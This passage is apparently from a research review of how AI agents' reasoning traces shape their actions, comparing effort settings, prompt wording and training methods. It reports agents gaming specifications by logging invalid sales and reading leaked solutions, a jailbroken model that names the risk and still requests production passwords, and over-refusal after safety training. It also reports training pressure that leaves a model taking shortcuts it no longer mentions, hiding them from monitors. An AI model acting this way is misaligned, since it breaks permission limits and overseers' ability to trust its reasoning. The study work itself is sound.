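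Scalena and colleagues left out questions that the model could answer without reasoning, which probably removed most of the easy ones. Their results therefore conflict less with *Reasoning Theater* than they seem to.

After the answer had settled, the models often kept hedging and rechecking their work, but their forced answers stayed the same. Corrupting numbers after that point did much less damage than corrupting them before it, though the comparison wasn't quite fair. When the researchers altered the earlier numbers, they also removed all the later text, where the model might have caught the mistake.

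However, an answer that appears early isn't always settled. In his addition experiments, Dalton used a stricter definition, counting a model as committed only once every later forced answer was correct. The models sometimes answered correctly from the prompt alone, but their forced answers then got worse partway through the reasoning, and they committed near the end. Testing only the first and last points would have missed this.

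Scalena and colleagues caution that agent tasks may have no comparable point, since an agent doesn't always work toward a single final answer. Model size is the nearest thing to a test of difficulty in the lock task. Reasoning lowered the violation rate by about 20 percentage points for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but by only 11.5 points for the 14-billion-parameter model, which already made better direct decisions. The trend doesn't extend to the smallest models. Reasoning lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's rate by only 15.7 points, because that model still made many mistakes when it reasoned.

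## Reasoning effort and prompt wording in realistic agent tasks

The lock task compared agents that reasoned with agents that didn't. Developers more often choose how much an agent reasons, because many current models have an effort setting that ranges from low to high or beyond. They can also rewrite the agent's instructions. If the prompt largely determines what an agent does, extra effort should seldom change its behavior, while a new instruction should change it easily.

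Extra reasoning effort barely affected whether one coding agent made unnecessary changes, but it greatly altered how another searched for solutions. Changes in prompt wording often had large effects. Most of these experiments record only what the agent did over a whole run, so they measure both links together.

### Bugs that someone has already fixed

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents reports of bugs that had already been fixed. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and applied the correct fix before the agent started. The right action was to leave the code alone, though the agent could add tests, comments or documentation without penalty.

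In the main test, the agent had a working environment and the project's version history, whose latest entry was the fix. The five models still changed the code unnecessarily in 35% to 65% of cases.

The researchers varied the effort setting of GPT-5.4 mini, giving it only the bug report. It correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra high, each with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. They found no significant effect and concluded that more deliberation can't overcome the agent's bias toward acting.

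That conclusion is a little too strong. The rate rose at every step, and the paper's test could not have reached significance, because with four levels even a perfect ordering gives a p-value of 0.083. If we treat the lowest and highest levels as independent samples, the data are consistent with anything from a 5-point fall to a 14-point rise. But the paper's main results give 60.5% for the same model and prompt at extra-high effort, 5.3 points below the effort test's figure for that setting. That gap is larger than the 4.3-point difference between the lowest and highest effort levels. Any effect of effort here is probably small.

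Changing the instructions mattered much more. The table shows how often each model correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction added to the bug report | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 65.0% |
| "Please edit the codebase to address the following task" | 36.5% | 56.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 47.5% | 65.5% |
| Reproduce the issue; if it isn't there, report that and change nothing; otherwise fix it | 88.5% | 80.5% |

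GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone 52 percentage points more often when the instructions allowed it to do nothing than when they asked for an edit. When the instructions asked it to reproduce the bug but didn't mention that it could leave the code alone, it did worse than with no added instruction.

To see why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 label what Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in each run. When they asked Claude to reproduce the bug and then fix it, it acknowledged in 79.5% of runs that the bug was already gone but left the code alone in only 65.5%. So in at least 14% of runs, it recognised that there was nothing to fix and edited the code anyway. This figure is approximate because the labels missed a quarter of the behaviours that human annotators had marked. When given the option to change nothing, Claude recognised the fix about as often, in 81.0% of runs, but then nearly always left the code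 alone.

Those edits could mean that Claude's actions didn't follow its reasoning, or that Claude reasoned that the user wanted a change regardless and acted on that. The labels can't distinguish these explanations because the researchers left out the reasoning text after finding that it misled the labelling model.

It is also unclear how much the best wording improved the agents' judgement. On 150 tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues replaced the correct fix with a faulty one written by a weaker model, so the agent needed to edit the code. When the prompt contained only the bug report, Claude wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. When the prompt gave the option to change nothing, these rates rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. Under both prompts, the agents left broken code alone at least as often as working code.

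These 150 tasks may be harder than average, since the weaker model had failed on them. When nobody had attempted a fix, the wording didn't reduce the share of bugs the agents fixed. But when a plausible fix was already in place, the same wording seems to have made the agents less willing to edit, without making them better at telling whether the fix worked.

### How frontier agents change their approach

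*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) compared effort levels in eight recent models, keeping the tasks, prompts and software around each model the same. The most striking change was on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks, where the version history accidentally contained the reference solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read that solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high effort.

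The researchers then removed the history and blocked most network access. GPT-5.6 Sol still tried to look up a solution online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra high, although the attempts failed. Its success rate at extra-high effort was 59.1%, down from 77.3% in the original environment.

Raising the effort setting therefore made a rare behavior common with the same instructions. This resembles revision, but part of the increase may come from longer runs. On tasks it solved at every level, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 14.7 model calls at low effort and 28.4 at extra high, so it had about twice as many opportunities to look for the answer. The probability that it did so at any one step may have risen much less.

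Effort can also change what an agent does without changing the result, so an experimenter who looks only at success rates can miss its effect. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 planned or ran nearly twice as many checks at its highest effort as at its lowest (12.3 versus 6.6 per run), even on tasks it passed at both.

Conversely, a change in outcomes doesn't prove that effort changed the agent's decisions. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high effort. Sun, Kwon and colleagues ran each task only once at each effort level. In a follow-up with four runs per task on another benchmark, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance.

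One result from *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, seems to show harm from extra effort more clearly. Raising effort from low to high improved five of ten models and made no significant difference to four, but Gemini 3.5 Flash's success rate fell from 13.5% to 3.0%. It got stuck in repetitive reasoning and reached the 20-step limit in 91.9% of its failed rounds. The extra reasoning mostly kept the agent from finishing, so the drop is weak evidence that it chose worse actions.

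### Less reasoning and no reasoning

These comparisons don't show what the agent would decide without reasoning, because a model at low effort still reasons. A study of specification gaming, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers didn't intend, shows that the difference between low effort and no reasoning matters. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measured this behavior in eight settings. In one, an agent has to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale.

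All six models with adjustable effort gamed the tasks more often at high effort than at low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models, however, gamed the tasks at least as often with no reasoning as at any other setting. Their rate of gaming fell between no reasoning and a little, then rose between a little and a lot. An experimenter who compared only low and high effort would wrongly conclude that reasoning makes these two models game the tasks more overall.

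The effect of reasoning effort also depended on the task. With more effort, the Claude models logged invalid sales less often, while OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro logged them more often. Forbidding the particular exploit reduced gaming in every model tested except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely gamed the tasks anyway, and brought gaming in the sales task almost to zero. As Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out, developers usually can't list every exploit in advance, so an ordinary instruction would probably help less.

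Turning reasoning off can also change the rest of the run. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. It seems to have made up for the missing reasoning by taking more steps, so comparing whole runs has the same weakness here as in the lock task.

The effort setting works differently across models. According to Sun, Kwon and colleagues, OpenAI trained its GPT-OSS models to follow effort keywords in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. Qwen3 can enforce a limit by cutting the reasoning off. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a penalty for exceeding a token budget, which on agent tasks also covers the text of tool calls. Changing the effort level in GPT-OSS therefore means changing the prompt, so effort and wording are not entirely separate in those models.

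Outside researchers can't read the full reasoning of most commercial models, including Claude. They can count how often GPT-5.6 Sol looks for a ready-made solution, but they can't check whether its reasoning trace contains reasons for doing so, or replace the trace to see whether the action changes.

### Three cases where reasoning led to a worse action

Smaller open models allow a closer look. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, built a system in which one model, the orchestrator, plans the work and passes subtasks to others that search the web, run code or read files. They compared runs with the orchestrator's reasoning on and off. In an appendix, they describe three cases where the orchestrator did worse with reasoning, all using Qwen3-8B:

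- On a problem that called for computation, it worked out an answer in its trace and never used the code tool. The answer was wrong. Without reasoning, it had used the tool and got the problem right.
- On a search task, it already had a strong belief about part of the question and wrote a query that looked for confirmation. Without reasoning, it found the answer with one neutral query.
- On a question about a particular version of an online document, it decided that the document was inaccessible and gave up without searching.

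The paper calls these cases representative but doesn't explain how the researchers chose them or how many others they found. It also describes seven cases where reasoning helped. In one, the orchestrator without reasoning made 15 calls to a nonexistent video tool, while with reasoning it found the answer through a single web search. Each case seems to compare one run in each mode, so some of the differences may be normal variation between runs.

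The overall results suggest that the harmful cases were exceptions. Orchestrator reasoning raised accuracy from 12.7% to 23.0% on GAIA and from 20.0% to 55.0% on AIME, a mathematics competition. On AIME, the reasoning orchestrator stopped using tools. Working in the trace instead of calling the code tool caused one of the three errors, but on AIME it coincided with much higher accuracy.

In all three cases, the action fits the agent's conclusion. An agent that decides a document is out of reach has no reason to search for it. The errors therefore seem to arise as the agent reasons from the prompt, as with the lock-task agent that miscounted toggles. Reasoning also made Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 Flash more likely to follow planted instructions.

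### Resuming from part of an earlier run

An agent's own earlier mistakes can also shape what it does next. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) started agents partway through earlier runs that had succeeded or failed, using tasks where the agents succeeded between 20% and 80% of the time. Each new run began with either the first one or two steps of an earlier run or all but the last one or two. The software repeated the earlier tool calls so that the agent resumed from a consistent state. They ran each condition 15 times.

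The effect depended on the task. In two of the tasks, the agent had to form and test hypotheses to identify either a molecule from its spectra or the ions in a solution. On these, a good start hardly helped, and success rose sharply only when the agent resumed one or two steps before the end of a successful run. Resuming near the end of a failed run cut the success rate to 12% or less. When the task was to build a machine-learning model with a fairly standard procedure, agents that resumed near the end of a failed run still succeeded at least 40% of the time.

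Ríos-García and colleagues take the low success rates as a sign that mistaken reasoning strongly anchors the agent. That may be so, but the inserted steps contained actions and their results as well as reasoning. In the ion task, the agent has a limited amount of solution to test, and a failed run may already have wasted some. The last steps before a failure are also likely to include the mistake that caused it.

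When the agent resumes, its prompt already includes the earlier steps. The experiment therefore shows that an agent's history can largely determine the outcome, but it does not show whether the agent's new reasoning affects its next action. Researchers could test how much the earlier reasoning contributes by keeping the tool calls and results the same and replacing only the text between them.

The agents sometimes noticed a problem and carried on regardless. In one run, an agent proposed a molecule that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, noted that the measured signal came from three, and submitted the molecule as its answer.

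### Naming a risk and going ahead

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found similar behaviour in a safety test. They gave six models mock tools for jobs such as managing patient data or server passwords, then made requests that required a forbidden tool call. Many of the requests used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

They also varied the system prompt. One version added a paragraph telling the model to check that each action was authorised, and another encouraged it to call tools proactively. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of runs with neutral instructions, 73% with the safety paragraph and 16% with the encouragement. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 80%, 95% and 74%. DeepSeek V3.2 was an exception. Encouraging it to use tools led it to use them less, and its rate of avoiding forbidden calls rose from 21% to 50%.

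Much of the change came from whether the models used any tools. GPT-5.2 made no tool call in 22% of runs with neutral instructions, compared with 67% when the safety paragraph was present. Among runs with a tool call, 85% to 89% included at least one forbidden call under all three prompts. The safety wording may only have made the model less likely to use tools in general. But making no call can also be a sensible response to a forbidden request, so the figures don't rule out better judgement.

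Cartagena and Teixeira sorted the runs with forbidden calls by what the model had written. In 222 of Claude's 254 such runs, Claude identified the risk or the attempted manipulation in its reasoning before going ahead. In one example, a user asked Claude to act as an "evil confidant" who ignores security rules. Claude recognised this as a jailbreak and wrote that it should not help bypass security. It then reasoned that the tools' own access controls could determine what to allow, and requested four production passwords and keys. The researchers' enforcement software blocked these requests.

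The call contradicts Claude's warning but follows from its final argument that the access controls would handle any problem. The link from reasoning to action may therefore be strong even here. Someone monitoring the trace for mentions of risk would have found the warning and might have wrongly expected Claude to stop.

The figure of 222 doesn't measure how often naming a risk prevents a forbidden call, because it covers only runs where Claude made one. Claude may have named the risk just as often when it refused. The count is also rough because it comes from a keyword classifier that the researchers describe as exploratory. Across all six models, the classifier put 629 of 636 forbidden-call runs in the legal scenarios into this category, perhaps partly because ordinary legal terms such as "privilege" matched its keywords.

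The researchers didn't alter any of the traces. Macar and colleagues' resampling method could test the explanation about access controls. If Claude made the forbidden call less often when that argument was absent from its reasoning, the argument would be part of the cause.

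## Training agents to use their reasoning, and skipping it when it changes nothing

An agent that reasons at length and then does what it would have done anyway wastes computation. Developers can train the model so that its actions depend more on its written reasoning, or they can let it act directly when reasoning wouldn't change the action. Researchers have tested the training methods mainly on question answering, while the best evidence on skipping reasoning comes from agent tasks.

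Skipping reasoning works well on average. One method cut reasoning by a third to four fifths with almost no loss of success. The training results are harder to interpret, partly because a model that depends more on its reasoning will also act more reliably on the mistakes in that reasoning.

### Hiding the question from the answer

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, try to make the prompt affect the answer only by way of the reasoning. In terms of the two links, they want

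$$p(a \mid x, r) = p(a \mid r)$$

so that once the trace r is fixed, the prompt x makes no further difference. They fine-tune a model on four sets of examples:

- ordinary questions with correct reasoning and answers
- the same questions with a wrong answer and reasoning that leads to it
- questions with a misleading hint, followed by the original correct reasoning and answer
- correct reasoning and answers with the question removed

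The model learns to write reasoning only from the ordinary examples. On the other three sets, it is trained only on the answer that follows a given trace, so it doesn't learn to produce arguments for wrong answers.

CASE also changes how the model runs by blocking attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens, from the answer to the question. Any multiple-choice options stay visible. Some information about the question can still get through, because the model could see the question while it was reasoning, and its activations at the reasoning tokens may carry part of it forward. Accuracy was lower when the question was deleted altogether and the model answered from the text of the reasoning.

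Wang and colleagues tested their method on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using four sets of questions. Its combined score for dependence on reasoning averaged 37% higher than the best alternative's in each case, with almost identical accuracy (74.88% versus 74.80%). The table shows what each part of the method contributed for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The last three columns give the share of answers that changed after each replacement.

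| Version | Accuracy | Reasoning replaced with dots | Reasoning replaced with an argument for another answer | Question replaced, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 4.2% | 96.2% | 35.8% |
| Training only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 99.4% | 23.0% |
| Blocked attention only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 96.8% | 1.8% |
| Both | 94.4% | 63.6% | 97.6% | 0.2% |

Blocking attention accounts for nearly all of the rise in the dots column. That rise is close to inevitable, because a model that can see neither the question nor any reasoning has little information except the options. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, the researchers had to leave the statement visible. Replacing the question on this dataset changed more of Llama's answers with CASE (48.0%) than without it (38.2%).

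The original Llama changed its answer 96.2% of the time when the reasoning argued for a different one, so it wasn't ignoring reasoning. It kept its answer after the dots because it could answer directly. CASE mostly removes that ability and does little to make the model's own reasoning reach a different conclusion from its direct answer. A model whose reasoning always agrees with its direct answer would therefore still show no revision.

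Wang and colleagues count a high figure in the fourth column as a success, but it also means the model gives up a correct answer almost every time it reads an argument for a wrong one. In the lock task, an agent that miscounted toggles would still move the locked file, and with attention blocked it couldn't look back at the announcements before acting. The researchers didn't test CASE on agents, which often have to copy exact details such as file paths from the prompt. An agent under CASE might get these details wrong unless its reasoning repeated them.

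### Rewarding answers that form gradually

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, instead reward a model for reaching its answer during the reasoning. They cut each trace at eleven evenly spaced points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and make the model answer several times at each. They measure confidence as the share of these answers that match the final one. If the share doesn't rise clearly along the trace (a rank correlation below 0.4), they call the model prematurely confident.

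They used OpenAI's o3-mini to look for logical flaws in traces from two 32-billion-parameter models. On commonsense questions, prematurely confident traces had 0.47 flaws on average, compared with 0.17 for the others. The relative difference was smaller on law-school admission questions (5.84 versus 4.36) and slight on graduate-level science (2.78 versus 2.50) and multi-step stories (1.14 versus 1.05).

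The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning, as one would expect if the model had fixed its answer in advance. But the paper's main example is doubtful. The question asks which idea a man called James might not like. The model wrote that he would probably favor "control model", then chose "manual". The paper treats this as a contradiction, but the question asks what James would dislike, so the model was right to reject an option he would favor.

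To discourage premature confidence, Gai and colleagues added a term to the reward in reinforcement learning. If c is the share of correct forced answers at each cut and w is a set of weights that fall along the trace, the score is

$$s = \sum_i w_i c_i$$

and training favors traces with a low score. Take three cuts with invented weights of 1, 0 and −1. A trace whose forced answers are correct 10%, 50% and 100% of the time scores 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. A trace that is correct every time at all three cuts scores 0, so the reward favors the first.

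In tests on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the largest gains came on hard versions of Countdown, a puzzle where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose by 42 percentage points, to 3.2 times its level under ordinary reinforcement learning, and the rate of flawed reasoning fell by 48 points. On the AIME mathematics competition, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose by 6.6 points. All of these tasks are question answering or puzzles.

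The reward can affect both links, since it favors some traces over others and changes how the model answers from an incomplete trace. The model can earn it by answering badly when interrupted, which would make its reasoning look more useful without improving it. The accuracy gains show that this isn't all that happened. Still, the method penalizes the model for being right early, which would be a poor goal for an agent whose easy decisions need no reasoning.

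Gai and colleagues also found that ordinary reinforcement learning produced more premature confidence on harder problems. This seems to conflict with *Reasoning Theater*, where answers to hard questions emerged gradually. Gai and colleagues explain their result by saying that a model rarely writes gradual reasoning on hard problems to begin with, so training has little to reinforce. The measure may also contribute to the result, because in the training experiments it compares forced answers with the correct answer. A model that never gets close therefore has a flat curve, just like one that knew the answer from the start.

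### Asking each step to matter

An approach that needs no training is to ask the model to reason more carefully. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tried this with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 reviews that it had to label as positive or negative. They deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time. Deletions changed the answer 14.1% of the time with the standard prompt, and 15.4% of the time when they told the model to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it.

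They conclude that a prompt can't make a model depend on its reasoning. The result is a little less clear, because the second prompt also lengthened the traces from an average of 12.3 steps to 17.6. Multiplying by the percentages suggests that the number of steps that mattered rose from about 1.7 to 2.7 per trace. Another prompt, which asked for the sentiment cues one by one, raised the share of steps that mattered from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

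Testing the effect of deleting single sentences can also miss a strong dependence on the reasoning trace as a whole. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the GSM8K math problems without reasoning and 96% with it, yet deleting one sentence from the trace changed only 1.4% of its answers. The model could presumably recover the missing step from the remaining sentences.

Basu and Chakraborty train a model to use its reasoning by deleting a random step and rewarding the model if its answer changes. A second version also sets a minimum for how much these deletions must shift the answer probabilities. They tried both versions on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 200 GSM8K problems. The average reward was −0.129 for the version with the minimum, compared with −0.343 for training on correctness alone.

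That is weak evidence that the problem was fixed, because average reward doesn't measure how much the steps matter. The paper measures that with a KL divergence, which is zero when deleting a step changes nothing. It stayed at 0.0000035 throughout training, which suggests the steps still had almost no effect. The limit also had no effect, because the researchers set it at −0.05 and a KL divergence can't be negative.

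The goal itself is also questionable, because this reward would penalize a model that rightly keeps its answer when one step is missing because it checked its work by a second route. Basu and Chakraborty also report that, across 11 models, those that depended more on individual steps tended to be more sycophantic, giving in more easily to misleading input from a user. With so few models, the correlation of 0.53 could be chance (p = 0.09), but it fits the concern that a model that follows its reasoning more closely will also follow it when it is wrong.

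### When training targets the written reasoning

Safety training aimed at the reasoning mostly increased refusals. Training on the text of a reasoning trace also risks teaching the model to stop mentioning a behavior without giving it up. Google found signs of this when it analyzed an existing training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, shortcut-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence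 that direct pressure caused the drop in the first run.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the ones it discussed fell by only about a tenth. Someone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have thought it had improved a lot.

These figures show that the model could take a shortcut without naming it. Its actions may still have depended on its reasoning, because other sentences in the trace could have led to the shortcut, as in the blackmail scenario.

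*Gemini 4 Argon*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes Google's policy of not training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. CASE and the reward for gradual confidence don't penalize particular words, so they avoid the most direct form of such training. The confidence reward could still favor traces in which the model holds back its conclusion until late. Gai and colleagues report an encouraging result on a safety benchmark, where their models mentioned misleading content more openly than before.

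### Removing reasoning that an action doesn't need

Cheng and colleagues have the opposite concern, that agents reason at many turns where it makes no difference. They took successful runs by Qwen3.5-9B, deleted all reasoning after a certain turn, and had the model choose each later action four times. Some reasoning supported only the next action, while some was enough for several turns.

Generating new actions for every possible deletion is expensive, so they looked for a cheaper test. They keep the action the agent originally took and calculate how much less likely it becomes without the reasoning:

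$$d = \ell(a \mid \text{reasoning kept}) - \ell(a \mid \text{reasoning removed})$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the action. A small d means the agent would probably have taken the same action without the reasoning. The measure comes close to a direct test for revision, since a large d means the reasoning made an otherwise unlikely action likely.

The method, RACE, goes through a run from the second turn onward. It removes a turn's reasoning only if d stays below a threshold for that action and every later one, and keeps it deleted when moving to the next turn. The researchers fine-tune the agent on the shortened runs, then use reinforcement learning on new runs. They apply the same test to the successful new runs and train the agent to end its reasoning immediately at turns that don't need it. After training, the agent decides when to reason.

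The table compares RACE with the same model trained in the usual way on full reasoning. The tasks are running simulated science experiments, shopping online, using everyday apps and answering questions that require searching.

| Benchmark | Success, usual training → RACE | Reasoning tokens per task | Turns with no reasoning under RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 74.6% → 73.3% | 2,073 → 1,403 | 70% |
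| WebShop | 52.0% → 53.4% | 2,702 → 535 | 56% |
| AppWorld | 65.3% → 65.1% | 3,545 → 1,900 | 52% |
| DeepSearch | 35.8% → 35.0% | 2,163 → 822 | 6% |

The reductions ranged from 32% to 80%, and the success rate fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. On three of the four benchmarks, the agent skipped reasoning on more than half of its turns. On the fourth, DeepSearch, it still reasoned on almost every turn, but more briefly.

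This is good evidence that agents can often act without new reasoning, but not that they can do without reasoning altogether. When an agent skips reasoning on a turn, its prompt may still include a plan from an earlier turn, and training also changed how the agent chooses actions without reasoning first. On ScienceWorld, reinforcement learning raised the share of turns without reasoning from 37% to 70%, but the average length of reasoning on the other turns roughly doubled, from 132 to 273 tokens, so the agent seems to have reserved reasoning for the harder turns.

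An agent can also skip too much reasoning. When the researchers left out the part of the method that stops reinforcement learning from rewarding unnecessary reasoning, the agent wrote only 124 tokens per WebShop task, and its success rate fell from 53.4% to 46.0%.

Averaging over tokens could also hide an important change. Suppose an action is 20 tokens long and removing the reasoning lowers the probability of one of them, a file name, from 0.9 to 0.1. The agent would usually pick a different file, yet d would be only about 0.11 (the natural log of 9, divided by 20). In the researchers' data, small values of d generally went with recovering the same action, but rare exceptions could matter. The violations that reasoning prevented in the lock task were also rare, and a benchmark that counts completed tasks might not show if they returned.

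### Letting agreement decide

In *Don't Overthink It*, Sethi (2026) proposes a method that needs no training. At each step, the software samples two actions from the model. If they match, the agent takes that action. If they differ, the software keeps sampling until at least 75% of the samples agree or it reaches a limit of four or eight samples, then takes the most common action. The method decides when to take more samples rather than when to write a reasoning trace, but it similarly assumes that some decisions are too easy to need more computation.

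Sethi tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 50 GSM8K problems and 30 tasks in a small simulated house, where the agent has to find an object and put it somewhere.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Calls per problem | House tasks completed | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call per step | 78% | 1.00 | 36.7% | 5.87 |
| Always four | 82% | 4.00 | 36.7% | 24.67 |
| Up to four | 82% | 2.68 | 36.7% | 15.07 |
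| Always eight | 84% | 8.00 | 36.7% | 46.93 |
| Up to eight | 84% | 3.56 | 36.7% | 16.27 |

The adaptive method made 33% to 65% fewer calls than always taking a fixed number of samples, with no loss of accuracy. On the math problems, the extra samples may have helped a little, although the gap between 78% and 84% is only three problems. On the agent task, one call per step did just as well, so the adaptive method made more than two and a half times as many calls as it needed to.

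Sethi suggests that the model was too weak for the house tasks, no matter how many times it sampled. That weakness would also explain why agreement is a risky guide. Steps with high agreement occurred more often in tasks that the agent completed, but agreement only measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. If it chooses a particular wrong action 90% of the time, two samples will agree on that action 81% of the time, and the software will stop sampling.

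Agreement also can't show whether reasoning would change the decision. In *Why2Speak*, the model without reasoning nearly always interrupted when it should have stayed silent. An agreement rule would have treated these decisions as easy, yet reasoning reversed most of them. To learn where reasoning can safely be skipped, a developer has to compare direct and reasoned decisions on at least some prompts and check which were right.
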